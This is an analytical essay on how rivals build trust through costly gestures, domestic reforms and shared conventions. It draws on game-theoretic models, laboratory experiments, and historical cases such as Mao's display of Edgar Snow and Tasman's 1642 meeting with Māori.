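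Kydd's reply answers the claim that no suitable gesture can exist, but it doesn't show that real parties can find one. Suppose trust is 0.1 on each side and 1 in the payoff table stands for £10,000 in the second round. In the first round, it would have to stand for between £2,000 and £2,500. A benign party that overestimated trust at 0.15 would look for a first step worth between £3,000 and £4,286, and every amount in that range would deter a benign partner whose trust was really 0.1. Rivals usually cannot measure trust or the importance of a border post this precisely.

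The band can also close if one side is becoming more powerful. Suppose Ben's position is improving, so a hostile Ben would gain 3 instead of 1 by exploiting Ann in the second round. His expected reward for imitation is now 3t, and he keeps imitating until α exceeds 6t. When t is 1/3, that limit is 2, which is also the most a benign Ben would risk. If exploitation were worth more than 3, Ann could not use any first step to tell the two types apart.

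Yoder thinks that rising powers pose this problem in practice. In the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the international order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid containment and keep growing until it had more freedom to act. However, Yoder and Haynes cite several formal models of changing power in which reassurance remains possible. The simple calculation above leaves out other ways a rising state could signal its intentions, but it does show that Kydd's guarantee depends on how the gains from exploitation grow between the two rounds.

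The dispute has not ended. Rosato argued in the winter of 2014/15 that the intentions of great powers are inscrutable, and Kydd was among those who responded in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*. Both sides argued mainly about what rational states could learn, but people might ignore a good signal or be too afraid to send one.

### How people played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested this at Purdue University by having students play Kydd's game for money. They recruited 321 participants for 18 sessions and collected 8,046 observations. The payoffs were equivalent to those in the payoff table. In the second round, for example, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting the other player, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited.

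Yoder and Haynes formed new pairs at random for each game and told players the chance that their opponent was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They also randomly set the first-round stakes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times the second-round stakes. After the first round, each player guessed the opponent's type and stated their confidence in the guess. A correct guess earned 50 cents. Yoder and Haynes could then compare what a friendly move revealed about a player's type with what the opponent thought it revealed.

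Higher-stakes gestures did carry more information. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, but nearly 85% at the highest. If the two types were equally common overall, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of less than 1.5 and nearly 6. Ann needed a ratio of at least 1.5 when her trust in Ben was 0.4. Players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after a cooperative first move when the stakes were higher.

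Benign players cooperated at much the same rate at stakes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but less often at higher stakes. Hostile players' cooperation declined sooner, falling sharply between 0.2 and 0.4. As Kydd's theory implies, benign pairs were therefore most likely to cooperate in the second round after intermediate stakes, which were high enough to deter many hostile players without deterring too many benign ones.

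But benign pairs cooperated much less than the theory predicts. With all levels of trust combined, their highest rate of mutual cooperation was just over 40%, at stakes of 0.6. When trust was two thirds, the highest rate was 54%, at stakes of 1, although rational benign players with that much trust should have cooperated in the second round at every level of stakes. When trust was one third, benign pairs failed to reach mutual cooperation 60% to 80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1. For that level of trust, the band derived above starts at stakes of 2/3, so they should always have succeeded at stakes of 0.8 and 1.

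Part of the trouble was that many benign players never made the gesture. When cooperating in the first round was the better choice, given how other participants actually behaved, they defected 43.4% of the time. With trust of two thirds and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round was worth an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

These defectors also read other people's gestures more pessimistically. When the opponent cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 among benign players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the opponent's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those cooperators. Risk aversion might explain why someone refuses to cooperate, but it doesn't explain a less accurate guess. The fact that mutual defection is always an equilibrium of this game doesn't explain it either, because the players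 guessed after the opponent had cooperated.

Yoder and Haynes concluded that offensive realism fails as an account of what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. They found no sign that players improved with practice. Most participants were undergraduates, and experienced diplomats might do better. But the participants had information that real negotiators have to estimate. They knew the exact probability that the other player was benign and the exact size of the stakes, and they always saw the other's move correctly.

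This gives Ben a reason to choose a gesture that would still work if Ann were more suspicious than the theory assumes. He could try making the gesture larger, but an experiment on a different kind of cost suggests that increasing the size does not always help.

*The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023) reports four studies, with 1,440 Americans, of whether people who mean to cooperate are more willing to pay for the chance to say so. In the first, participants received $2 and could put any of it into a pool shared by four people. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally, so each dollar contributed returned only 50 cents to the contributor. An earlier task had shown which participants tended to match other people's contributions and which tended to be selfish.

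Before contributing, participants chose between a group that was free to join and one that asked members to give up some money to show that they intended to contribute a lot. Joining the second group cost 5 cents for some participants and 30 cents for others. Overall, about 42% of the cooperative participants and 26% of the selfish ones chose to pay, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. At 30 cents, the figures were 38% and 33%, a ratio of only about 1.15. Lang and colleagues had expected the higher price to separate cooperative from selfish participants better, but the lower price did.

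About as many participants paid at 30 cents (60 of 169) as at 5 cents (55 of 168), but the higher price changed who paid. One reason may be that the money was lost, like Ben's banknotes. Giving up 30 cents costs a selfish person as much as a cooperative one, and the selfish person has at least as much to gain from generous partners, so it is unclear in theory why this kind of cost would sort people at all. Lang and colleagues suggest looking at how people perceive the costs and benefits, and they note that blood donors think giving blood is less risky than non-donors do. A small sacrifice may seem natural to someone who already intends to help and pointless to someone who doesn't, while a larger one may make both think about the money.

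Lang and colleagues also assigned some people to make the sacrifice whether they wanted to or not. These people did not become more cooperative, so the gesture seems to have revealed an intention that was already there. However, all four studies concerned cooperation within a group, not rivals trying to calm each other. In Yoder and Haynes's game, where gestures exposed players to exploitation, a risk that was worse for hostile players, higher stakes did make gestures more informative.

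Low costs distinguished best between types of sender in Lang and colleagues' studies, but people in Quek's experiments gave most low-cost signals no more credit than free ones. A sender may therefore have to bear a higher cost than is needed to reveal its type before the receiver takes the signal seriously. Receivers can also misjudge how costly a gesture was.

### Reassuring a rival through reforms at home

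A government that cooperates with a rival risks the rival defecting, but it might avoid much of this risk by making a gesture whose results depend little on what the rival does. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue in "The Domestic Sources of International Trust" that domestic policies often build trust between rivals better than foreign policy steps such as arms cuts. A domestic policy can reveal something about a state's intentions abroad without giving an untrustworthy rival a chance to exploit that state.

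Kydd's game shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that in the first round a government decides whether to carry out a reform at home. A benign government gains 0.5α from the reform and a hostile one loses 0.5α, whatever the other country does. Each type gains or loses the same amount in the payoff table by cooperating with a cooperator. A hostile government still imitates until α exceeds 2t. But a benign government now gains from the reform even if its rival is hostile, so there is no upper limit on the stakes. With trust of 0.1, an ordinary gesture works only when α is between 0.20 and 0.25, while the reform works at any α above 0.20.

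A large reform therefore suits parties who could not risk a large concession to each other. In late 1986, the Soviet government let the physicist Andrei Sakharov, its best-known dissident, return from internal exile, and over the next two years it let many more Soviet Jews emigrate. These steps did not make the country easier to attack, but they impressed American officials, including Secretary of State George Shultz, who had doubted that the two governments could have compatible aims. It is hard to say how much of the later improvement in relations came from these reforms, because the Soviet Union was also making concessions on arms at the time.

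A rival can exploit almost any reform to some extent. A government that frees its press may gain from better information and less corruption, but it also makes it easier for foreign powers to spread propaganda. The argument holds only if the reform's benefits at home outweigh any harm a rival could do by exploiting it.

The bigger difficulty is that a government may reform for reasons unrelated to its foreign policy. A hostile government might release prisoners because it needs their skills, and a benign one might keep them locked up because it fears unrest. Yoder describes a similar problem with friendly gestures in general. The receiver often can't tell which issue the sender had in mind, and a hostile sender has good reason to suggest it was the one the receiver cares about most.

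Even an imperfect link can be useful, though. Suppose benign governments are three times as likely as hostile ones to carry out a certain reform. A rival whose trust began at 0.1 would raise it to 0.25 after seeing the reform, which is still too low for cooperation on the main issue. But if trust rises this far on both sides, the workable band for a first step in foreign policy moves from 0.20–0.25 to 0.5–1. The parties then have much more room for error when they choose an arms cut or a troop withdrawal.

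Even an illiberal reform can reassure another government. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried about the new leader, Park Chung-hee, who had once had Communist ties. His government cracked down on Communists at home, and the officials took this as a sign that it would be a reliable ally. The Soviet and Chinese governments would have had good reason to draw the opposite conclusion.

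## Working out what the gesture will mean to the other side

Kydd's theory lets Ben choose from a range of first steps, but it assumes that he and Ann agree on how much each step matters. Both players in the model know the payoffs, the stakes and what a benign or hostile player would do at those stakes, so Ben can work out exactly what Ann will conclude from his gesture. Most signalling models share this assumption. Blume and Board (2009) point out in *Language Barriers* that the sender and receiver in an equilibrium know each other's strategies by definition.

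Real neighbours have to guess how the other will interpret a gesture. Ben may see moving his shed as a large sacrifice, while Ann thinks he wanted to move it anyway. He may believe that only a friend would bring a gift, while people in her family bring gifts after a quarrel when they are about to ask for something.

### Meaning as a convention

An act can carry a message even if it has no effect of its own. The philosopher David Lewis explained how in *Convention* (1969), and Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* illustrates his idea with Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows how the British troops are coming, and Revere has to decide where to mount the defence. They agree that one lantern in the belfry means "by land" and two mean "by sea", though the opposite code would have worked just as well. Each man gets a payoff of 1 if they use the same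 code and 0 if they don't, so the best code for each depends only on what he expects the other to do.

Lewis counted a regular pattern of behaviour as a convention if the members of a group follow it, expect each other to follow it, and thereby solve a recurring coordination problem. There must also be another pattern they could have followed instead. In the ideal case, all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Later writers dropped some of these conditions but kept the central idea that, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it, conventions are arbitrary solutions to a group's coordination problems.

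People can form a convention without explicitly agreeing on it. They may choose the same solution because it seems natural, and each success sets a precedent for the next time. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found in *David Lewis in the lab* that small groups of participants quickly gave meanings to signals in this way, but less reliably when there were more than two situations to report or when some situations were more common than others.

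Suppose that people in Ben's home village end a quarrel by calling round with a gift, and stay away if they are still angry. In Ann's village, people end a quarrel by keeping a respectful distance, and call round only to make a demand. Each custom works among people who share it. But if Ben moves in next door to Ann and calls round with a gift after a quarrel, she will take the visit to mean the opposite of what he intended, even though each of them has followed their own custom correctly.

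Lewis's account fits lanterns better than gestures that require a sacrifice. Ben loses the same amount of garden by moving his shed whatever anyone thinks the move means, so its meaning isn't wholly arbitrary. But Ann still has to judge how much he minds the loss and what sort of person would accept it, and she learned to judge such things from the people around her. Philosophers also disagree about how far convention explains language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson among those who think it explains nothing. A gift or a salute is much simpler than a language, and closer to the lanterns.

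### Not knowing which signals the other side has

Revere and the sexton both know the whole code. Blume and Board asked what happens when each side is unsure how much of the code the other knows. In their model, a sender may be unable to use some messages, and a receiver may be unable to tell some apart.

Suppose that the cost of repairing the damaged fence is again equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, but Ben now wants no more than the true cost, so he has no reason to mislead Ann. He can always say that the fence is "damaged", but he is new to the language and has only an even chance of also knowing how to say "badly damaged". Under Blume and Board's equations, if Ben knows both phrases, he says "badly damaged" when the cost is above about £62, and Ann then pays £81. If he says "damaged", she pays £43, which is a compromise between the £50 that would be right if he knew no other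 phrase and the £31 that would be right if he knew both and chose this one. She pays the wrong amount in either case, although nobody has lied or made a mistake.

Blume and Board suggest that silence could be the message a sender always has, in which case their point also applies when a gesture is missing. Suppose Ann puts the probability that Ben is benign at 1/3, and she expects a gesture from 60% of benign neighbours and 20% of hostile ones. If Ben does not make the gesture, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and the probability falls to 0.2. But if she thinks there is an even chance that he has never heard of the custom, the ratio is 0.7/0.9 and the probability falls only to 0.28. A receiver who forgets that newcomers may not know the custom will judge them too harshly.

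The receiver's limited grasp of the language can also cause trouble. Suppose Ben can call the damage "slight", "moderate" or "severe", but Ann very probably cannot tell the last two words apart. He then does best to use "slight" for everything up to about £50, rather than the £33 he would use with a fluent listener. If the repair costs £45, he says "slight" and she pays £25. If she turns out to be fluent, "moderate" would have brought him about £62, which is closer to the actual cost. In the published version of *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board (2013) add that communication can suffer severely even when it is common knowledge that both sides know the language well enough.

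In these examples, the two sides want the same thing and still communicate something. *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* (Blume and Board, 2013) shows that rivals can do much worse. In one of its examples, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both play safe. A player who cooperates alone loses 10, while the other gets 2. Half the time, though, conditions are bad and cooperating is ruinous. Only one player, the sender, knows the conditions, and she can send one message before they both choose. If it is common knowledge that she has both a "good" and a "bad" message, she can report the conditions and they can cooperate whenever these are good.

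Suppose there is a small doubt about whether the sender has both messages. A receiver who thinks she may have had only one message available learns little from it and plays safe. A sender who has both messages, but fears that she faces such a receiver, also plays safe. She would still like to say "good", because she gets 2 instead of 1 if the receiver cooperates, which is the motive to mislead that Aumann described. A receiver who knows that she has both messages, but suspects that she is in this position, therefore disbelieves "good" and plays safe. The same reasoning applies at every further layer of what each knows about the other's knowledge, so the players never cooperate, even when they have many layers of such knowledge.

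Blume and Board proved that this cannot happen when the players' interests coincide completely. As long as the receiver can usually guess which messages the sender has, doubts about the deeper layers barely lower the players' average payoff. Lewis's demand for common knowledge thus matters most between parties whose interests partly conflict. The collapse also requires cooperation to be risky enough that each player strictly prefers to play safe when the other has a 50% chance of doing so. The payoff table from the first section just misses this condition, because a benign player is indifferent at those odds. The model also allows only one message, whereas real parties can keep talking.

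Ben faces four risks. Ann may not notice his gesture, may misjudge how much he gave up to make it, may take it to mean the opposite of what he intended, or may see it as a sign that he will give in.

### A gesture that goes unnoticed

Ann's trust is still 1/3, so the odds that Ben is benign are 1 to 2. He needs a gesture with a likelihood ratio of at least 2 to bring her to even odds, where she can cooperate. If she sees what he did but takes it for ordinary behaviour, the ratio is 1 and her trust stays at 1/3. Ben may then believe that he sent a clear message and that she didn't respond.

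Something like this seems to have happened between China and the United States in 1970, when they had no diplomatic relations. On 1 October, Mao Zedong reviewed the National Day celebrations from the balcony of the Gate of Heavenly Peace in Beijing, with the American journalist Edgar Snow at his right, according to The New York Review of Books. A Dutch account of the day, DBNL's *Peking*, says that the premier, Zhou Enlai, had gone over to the foreign guests and brought Snow to Mao's side. Snow later wrote that the gesture meant important changes in relations were coming. He observed that no American had received such an honour in the new China, and that nobody in Asia did such a thing in public without a purpose.

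Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that Washington had missed the point of Snow's appearance at the parade. Snow had known Mao since the 1930s, and Zhou had called him China's "best friend abroad", so China might well have honoured him even if it had no interest in Nixon. Someone familiar with Chinese ceremony would have noticed where Snow stood, but an official who saw only an old friend of the regime at a parade had little reason to change his mind about China.

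Mao then put the message into words, with an invitation that was much easier to understand than Snow's place on the balcony. He met Snow on 18 December, and the University of Maryland's *Record of Conversation* (1970) contains a transcript. The following year, Snow reported in *Life* that Nixon would be welcome in China "either as a tourist or as President", as quoted in *Time*. Another *Time* article, *Why Nixon Is Relatively Good*, called Snow's report the first public indication that Mao was willing to meet Nixon.

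Zhou and Mao almost certainly displayed Snow on purpose, since Zhou fetched him in front of a huge crowd. Snow's explanation of what they meant by it is probably right, because it fits the invitation that followed, but he wrote with hindsight, and Chinese archives remain largely closed. Songramer Notebook's *Kissinger's secret trip to china* adds that scholars using Chinese-language sources have found Beijing just as eager as Washington to signal interest in a new relationship. The claim that Washington missed the signal rests heavily on Kissinger's recollection. He was in a position to know, but memoirs are selective, and the same article suggests that, to avoid provoking American conservatives, he left out of his what he had told Zhou about Taiwan.

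### A cost the receiver underestimates

Ann may recognise a gesture but underestimate its cost to Ben. Blume and Board left the case of privately known costs to later work, but Kydd's two-round game shows what can go wrong. With trust of 1/3, the stakes of the first round have to be between 2/3 and 2 times those of the second. Ben believes the ratio is 1, which is within this range, but Ann believes it is only 0.5, which is below it.

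Ben thinks the stakes are high enough to deter a hostile player from imitating a benign one. Ann thinks imitation means giving up only 0.25 for an expected reward of 0.33, so a hostile player has good reason to try it. Suppose both are benign and cooperate in the first round. Ben concludes that Ann is benign and cooperates again, but Ann learns very little from Ben's move. If she thinks more than half of hostile players would have done the same, her trust stays below one half, and she defects. Ben then gets −0.5 in the second round instead of the 1 he expected, and Ann gets 0.5 when she could also have had 1.

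Her defection will also puzzle him. He thinks a hostile Ann would have defected in the first round, when there was already plenty to gain, so she has behaved like neither type.

If Ben knew that Ann saw only half the real stakes, he could raise them. She would see more than 2/3 if the real stakes were above 4/3, and the most he can risk is 2, so stakes of 1.5 would work. He can correct only a limited amount of underestimation this way, because the top of the band, 2t/(1 − 2t), is only 1/(1 − 2t) times the bottom, 2t. If Ann sees less than a fraction 1 − 2t of the real stakes, any step large enough to impress her is too dangerous for him.

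| Trust on each side (t) | Smallest share of the real stakes that Ann can see, if any first step is to work |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 1/3 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 20% |

The parties who trust each other least therefore have the least room to misjudge the sacrifice a gesture involves. An error in the other direction is dangerous for Ann because, if she thought the stakes were 1 when they were really 0.5, a hostile Ben could find it worthwhile to imitate a benign one, and she would believe him.

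Misjudgements like these are likely because the size of a sacrifice depends on how much the sender wanted what it gave up. Yoder compares the receiver's task to an equation with two unknowns, because the receiver has to work out both what the sender wants on an issue and how much the sender cares about it. He lists four possible reasons for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. If China gave up a reef there, American officials could not tell how much it had sacrificed without knowing which of these had made it want the reef.

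### A gift that reads as a trap

Ben's gesture may also count against him. Suppose he brings Ann an expensive gift. Where he comes from, 60% of benign people and 20% of hostile people would do this after a quarrel, a likelihood ratio of 3. He expects her odds that he is benign to rise from 1:2 to 3:2, which would raise her trust from 33% to 60%. Where she comes from, 30% of benign people and 60% of hostile people would bring such a gift, because accepting it would put her in the giver's debt. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, so the odds fall to 1:4 and her trust falls to 20%.

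She would have cooperated at 60% trust. At 20%, cooperating is worth −0.2 to her and defecting 0.1, so she defects. She would have defected without the gift too, but Ben's next gesture now needs a ratio of 4 to bring her to even odds, up from 2 before the gift.

Ben can see only that Ann has become colder. By his own norms, a generous gift should have helped, so he may decide that this one was too small. Suppose each further gift of the same size multiplies the odds by the same ratio as the first:

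| Gifts | Trust Ben expects | Ann's trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| One | 60% | 20% |
| Two | 82% | 11% |
| Three | 93% | 6% |

A larger gift makes matters worse because size strengthens whatever the gift already means. Ben sees a larger gift as a bigger sacrifice, which a hostile person would be less willing to make, but Ann sees it as a bigger debt, which a hostile person would gain more by imposing. Experimenters have seen people in parts of New Guinea turn down offers that were more than fair. In practice, the effect rarely grows in step with the giving, since Ann may learn less from the third gift than from the first, but her trust would still fall.

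A bigger gesture therefore helps if Ann underestimated how much Ben gave up to make the first one, but does harm if she took it to mean the opposite of what he intended. She responds coldly in both cases, so Ben has to find out which mistake she made before he tries anything bigger.

Historians have suggested that a signal taken to mean the opposite of what was intended played a part in the first known meeting between Europeans and Māori. The Dutch explorer Abel Tasman anchored two ships in what is now Golden Bay, New Zealand, on 18 December 1642. That evening, canoes of the Ngāti Tūmatakōkiri tribe approached, and the two sides called out to each other. The Prow's *The first meeting*, a local history, quotes Tasman's journal, in which a warrior blew several times on an instrument and the Dutch told their sailors "to play them some tunes in answer". The Dutch later fired a cannon, and the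 canoes fled to the shore.

More canoes came out the next day. The Dutch waved linen and knives, presumably as goods to trade, and tried to coax the crews aboard. Tasman decided to move closer inshore because "these people apparently sought our friendship". Then the crew of one canoe rammed a small boat passing between the ships and killed four sailors. (A second journal from the voyage, NZETC's *Journal kept on the New Voyage round the South in East India*, names three dead and records that the Dutch had thought the canoes were coming to make peace.) As the ships left, eleven more canoes approached. A man in one of them held up a small white flag, and the Dutch shot him.

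The best-known reading is that the Māori trumpet was a ritual challenge. Bibliolore gives a strong version of this, in which the Māori invited the strangers to fight and the Dutch accepted by playing what they meant as welcoming tunes. In another version, the Māori took the pale strangers for patupaiarehe, ghosts or fairy folk who stole women and children, and blew the trumpets to scare them off. The cannon may have made a worse impression than the music. The Dutch could use a gun as a routine signal, but it can hardly have sounded routine to people who had never encountered firearms. Five days earlier, according to the translation in Papers Past's *Golden Bay in 1642*, the Dutch had fired a gun and hoisted a white flag, after which the ships' council met.

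Other explanations do not depend on the trumpets. Other tribes had been raiding Ngāti Tūmatakōkiri, who therefore had reason to be wary of any strange vessel. The archaeologist Ian Barber argues that the Dutch had anchored near fields of kūmara, or sweet potato, during the growing season, and that a hungry crew looked like a threat to the crop. He told the Otago Daily Times, in *Food fears sparked attack on Tasman crew*, that it is not enough to say Māori disliked strangers. If he is right, the Dutch might have faced much the same danger even if they had kept silent.

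The exchange of calls and the killings are well documented, and the two Dutch journals make it likely that the crew hoped for friendly relations. The Māori call was probably a challenge, but Waitangi Treaty Grounds notes that people also used the shell trumpet to announce and to welcome, and Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says only that sounding the instrument "may have been" a challenge. It is a plausible guess that the Dutch reply led to the attack. Tasman recorded no provocation, and the Māori account is missing because, as the NZ Herald reports, invading tribes later destroyed Ngāti Tūmatakōkiri.

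Tasman had no such doubts. He named the place Murderers' Bay and, in a passage The Prow quotes, concluded that the Dutch should regard the people who lived there "as enemies".

### A concession taken for weakness

Ann can also read Ben's friendliness correctly and respond by asking for more. Suppose he offers to give up half a metre of the disputed strip to show he wants peace. If she feared he meant to take over her garden, the offer may calm her. But if she thinks they are haggling over the strip, the offer suggests he does not want it much, and she may claim the other half as well. The payoff table leaves this problem out because it contains no prize for the players to divide.

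Yoder calls these two situations reassurance and coercive bargaining. They differ in how each party would like to mislead the other. In reassurance, a party wants to appear to have compatible aims so that the other side will not arm or act against it. In bargaining, both sides already know that they want the same thing, and each tries to appear more determined to fight for it than it is. An offer to give way therefore makes the sender's aims look more compatible in reassurance, but makes the sender look less determined in bargaining.

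A party to a bargain can look weak by being moderate, even if it concedes nothing. If Ben really will go to court over the strip, he loses nothing by swearing to the whole street that he will, since he never has to go back on it. Fearon argued that a determined party would make the strongest commitment it could, so a limited commitment reveals a lack of resolve. This holds only if a party that means its commitment loses nothing by making it a strong one. Yoder argues that this is often true in bargaining, but that even a benign sender usually has to give something up to make a friendly gesture, so a modest gesture of reassurance need not be insincere.

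A sender can check whether it has reason to reassure the receiver. According to Yoder, it does only if the receiver is unsure whether their aims are compatible, the aims are not too far apart, and the receiver could protect itself in ways that would hurt the sender. If Ann could do nothing to hurt Ben, he would have no need to calm her and would get more by appearing stubborn. If he tried to reassure her anyway, she might conclude that he was unwilling to face a dispute.

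Growing power makes friendly gestures harder to believe and threats more credible, so a rising party may find it easier to threaten convincingly than to reassure. If Ben's position is improving, Ann has more reason to believe his threats, because he will be even more willing to fight later.

Many disputes involve both settings at once. Yoder describes the United States and China as bargaining over Taiwan while American officials remained unsure whether China would uphold or challenge the international economic order. A threat also needs some reassurance to work. Schelling observed that "stop or I'll shoot" is useless unless the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. The other side has no reason to make concessions to a party that seems too accommodating, or to one that seems bent on attacking whatever it does.

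Ben might limit the damage by saying which issue he cares about most. If he tells Ann that he will give way over the hedge but not over the path to his back door, he gives up his chance of winning on the hedge but makes his firmness about the path more believable. Yoder cites the United States in the 1960s, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible by acknowledging that it would back down over Czechoslovakia.

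The same statement is much less believable if Ann is still unsure whether Ben is hostile, because a hostile Ben would want her to think that their quarrel is limited to something she can give up. In the 1930s, for example, Nazi Germany told the Allies that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Yoder develops these contrasts mainly from formal models and the existing literature, and uses historical cases as illustrations. He treats how often each kind of signal occurs as an empirical question.

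A relationship can also move from one setting to the other. For years, China played down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea under the slogan "hide capabilities and bide time". As its growth slowed and China and the United States came to see their aims as incompatible, China began to advertise its willingness to fight for those claims. American officials who once asked whether Chinese restraint was sincere could now take the same restraint as a sign that China was ready to settle for less.

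## What experiments show about culture and the reading of gestures

Ben's gift failed because people in Ann's village expect such gifts mostly from neighbours with bad intentions. Many experiments show that groups respond differently to the same act, but far fewer show people misreading each other as a result. A cold response can also have other causes, since a receiver who starts with very little trust may understand a gesture perfectly and still refuse to cooperate.

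### Generous offers refused in New Guinea

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives some money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would take any offer. Nearly all the early experiments used university students, who refuse an offer of 20% about half the time and, as proposers, most often offer half.

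A team of anthropologists and economists took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, reported the results in 2001. The players divided roughly a day's local wages or more, played once, and in most places did not know who their partner was. Six of the groups show how much behaviour varied:

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Refusals among offers of 20% or less |
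|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Hadza, big camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |

The Hadza mostly refused low offers. The Au and the Gnau, who speak related languages, refused offers above half nearly as often as offers below it. Among offers above 20%, the Au and Gnau together refused 14 of 48, the Hadza refused 4 of 34, and the Tsimane and Machiguenga refused none.

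An offer of more than half looks generous, and Henrich and colleagues attribute the refusals to local customs about gifts. In these societies, as in many others in New Guinea, anyone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, must repay it when the giver chooses. A large gift also places the receiver below the giver. People therefore often refuse very generous gifts, and very generous offers in the game may have caused the same anxiety. These customs do not explain why the same groups refused low offers, but ordinary resentment of unfairness may.

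Since the partners were anonymous and played only once, no proposer could have collected the debt. The gift explanation therefore holds only if players brought a habit from daily life into a game where it served no purpose. Players elsewhere did seem to do this. When the Orma of Kenya played a game about contributing to a common fund, they quickly named it after *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for village schools and roads, and they gave a generous 58% of their stake. The gift explanation fits what anthropologists know of Au and Gnau life, but the players have not confirmed it. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, a longer account of the project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports that nobody interviewed them after the game.

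Some of the differences between societies might come from how the researchers ran the game. Au and Gnau players could talk while they waited, received a fee for turning up, and heard that the money belonged to the first player. The Aché of Paraguay played under the same three conditions and refused none of 51 offers. The comparison is imperfect because most Aché offers were close to half, but it suggests that the procedure probably didn't cause the Au and Gnau refusals. Misunderstanding is another possible explanation, since players who chose at random would also have refused high and low offers equally often. However, the researchers tested everyone's understanding and excluded anyone who seemed not to grasp the rules.

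Players may also have suspected that others would hear about their choices, or that they would meet their partner again. Henrich and colleagues doubt this because of conversations with participants in many of the societies and evidence from richer countries. Neither reason settles the matter for the Au and Gnau, who live in small villages, eat in public and can hardly keep a secret. If they did expect others to find out, accepting a large offer could have created a real debt, which would strengthen the gift explanation.

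The experiment shows that norms differ between societies, but it does not show people from different societies misreading each other, because the proposer and responder in every pair came from the same society. An Au proposer knew the local rules about gifts as well as the responder did, and still had about a one in four chance of being refused.

Knowing a player's society also helps only a little in predicting that player's offer. Differences between groups accounted for about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Average offers were easier to predict, since a society's gains from cooperation outside the family, together with its size, complexity and use of markets, accounted for 47% of the variation in them. (In the 2001 report, which used a slightly different measure, the figure was 68%.) But averages can also vary widely within a single people. Hadza in the big camp offered 40% on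 average and those in small camps 27%, a gap almost as large as the one between the Au and the Machiguenga.

### The same anger, with and without a stated norm

A more direct test keeps the sender's act the same and changes only who receives it. Hajo Adam, Aiwa Shirako and William Maddux did this in 2010 with anger in negotiations. Receivers have to interpret anger much as they would a friendly gesture, by asking who would show it and whether it is proper. Their paper opens with a summit in February 1994, at which President Clinton used unusually blunt language to press Japan to open its markets. The prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, urged him to abandon threats and anger, and the talks ended in an impasse.

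In the first experiment, 130 students at a university in the western United States imagined selling technical equipment to a client who kept demanding a warranty. Some read that the client spoke angrily, and others read that the client did not. Students of European descent said they were more likely to give an angry client the warranty than a calm one, and students of East Asian descent said they were less likely to.

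In the second experiment, 155 students bargained over the price, warranty and service contract for mobile phones. A higher score gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. They believed they were dealing with another student, but a computer made the same series of offers to everyone. For half of them, it added lines such as "This offer makes me really angry." Again, European Americans conceded more when the offers came with the angry lines, while East Asians conceded less. This cultural difference accounted for about 8% of the variation in concessions not explained by other factors.

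Both groups rated the angry counterpart as equally angry, so they saw the same act and there was no misperception in the sense used earlier. They differed in how they responded.

The third experiment, with 182 students, tested whether norms caused the difference. The researchers told some participants that most people express anger in negotiations and that doing so was acceptable in the study. They told others that most people don't and that it was unacceptable. A third group was told nothing about anger, and in that group European Americans conceded more to the angry counterpart than East Asians did. The gap disappeared in the other two groups. East Asians who were told that anger was acceptable conceded as much as European Americans usually did, and European Americans who were told that it was unacceptable conceded as little as East Asians usually did.

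This is the best evidence here that a norm can change the effect of an act, because the researchers assigned the norm at random. It also suggests that such a difference need not be deeply ingrained, since a sentence or two of instructions removed it. However, all the participants were studying in America, and they bargained by computer with someone whose background they did not know.

In real negotiations, people usually know the other side's background, and they expect different behaviour from different groups. Adam and Shirako (2013), in *Not all anger is created equal*, varied the angry negotiator's background and found that anger from an East Asian drew more cooperation than anger from a European American. They traced this to a stereotype that East Asians rarely show emotion, which makes their anger seem more significant. Rank can also matter. In a hiring experiment, Koreans were more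 willing than Americans to hire an applicant who had shown anger as a leader, but less willing if the applicant had shown it as a co-worker. A rule such as "East Asians dislike anger" would therefore mislead a negotiator in many situations.

### A smile where people expect deceit

A smile is a form of cheap talk, and much closer to the gestures Ben might make. In *Be Careful Where You Smile*, Krys, Vauclair and colleagues predicted that people in more corrupt countries would trust smiles less, because they are more used to deceit. They showed photographs of smiling and unsmiling people to 5,216 respondents in 44 cultures and asked how honest and intelligent each person seemed. They analysed the answers of the 4,519 who completed all of these ratings.

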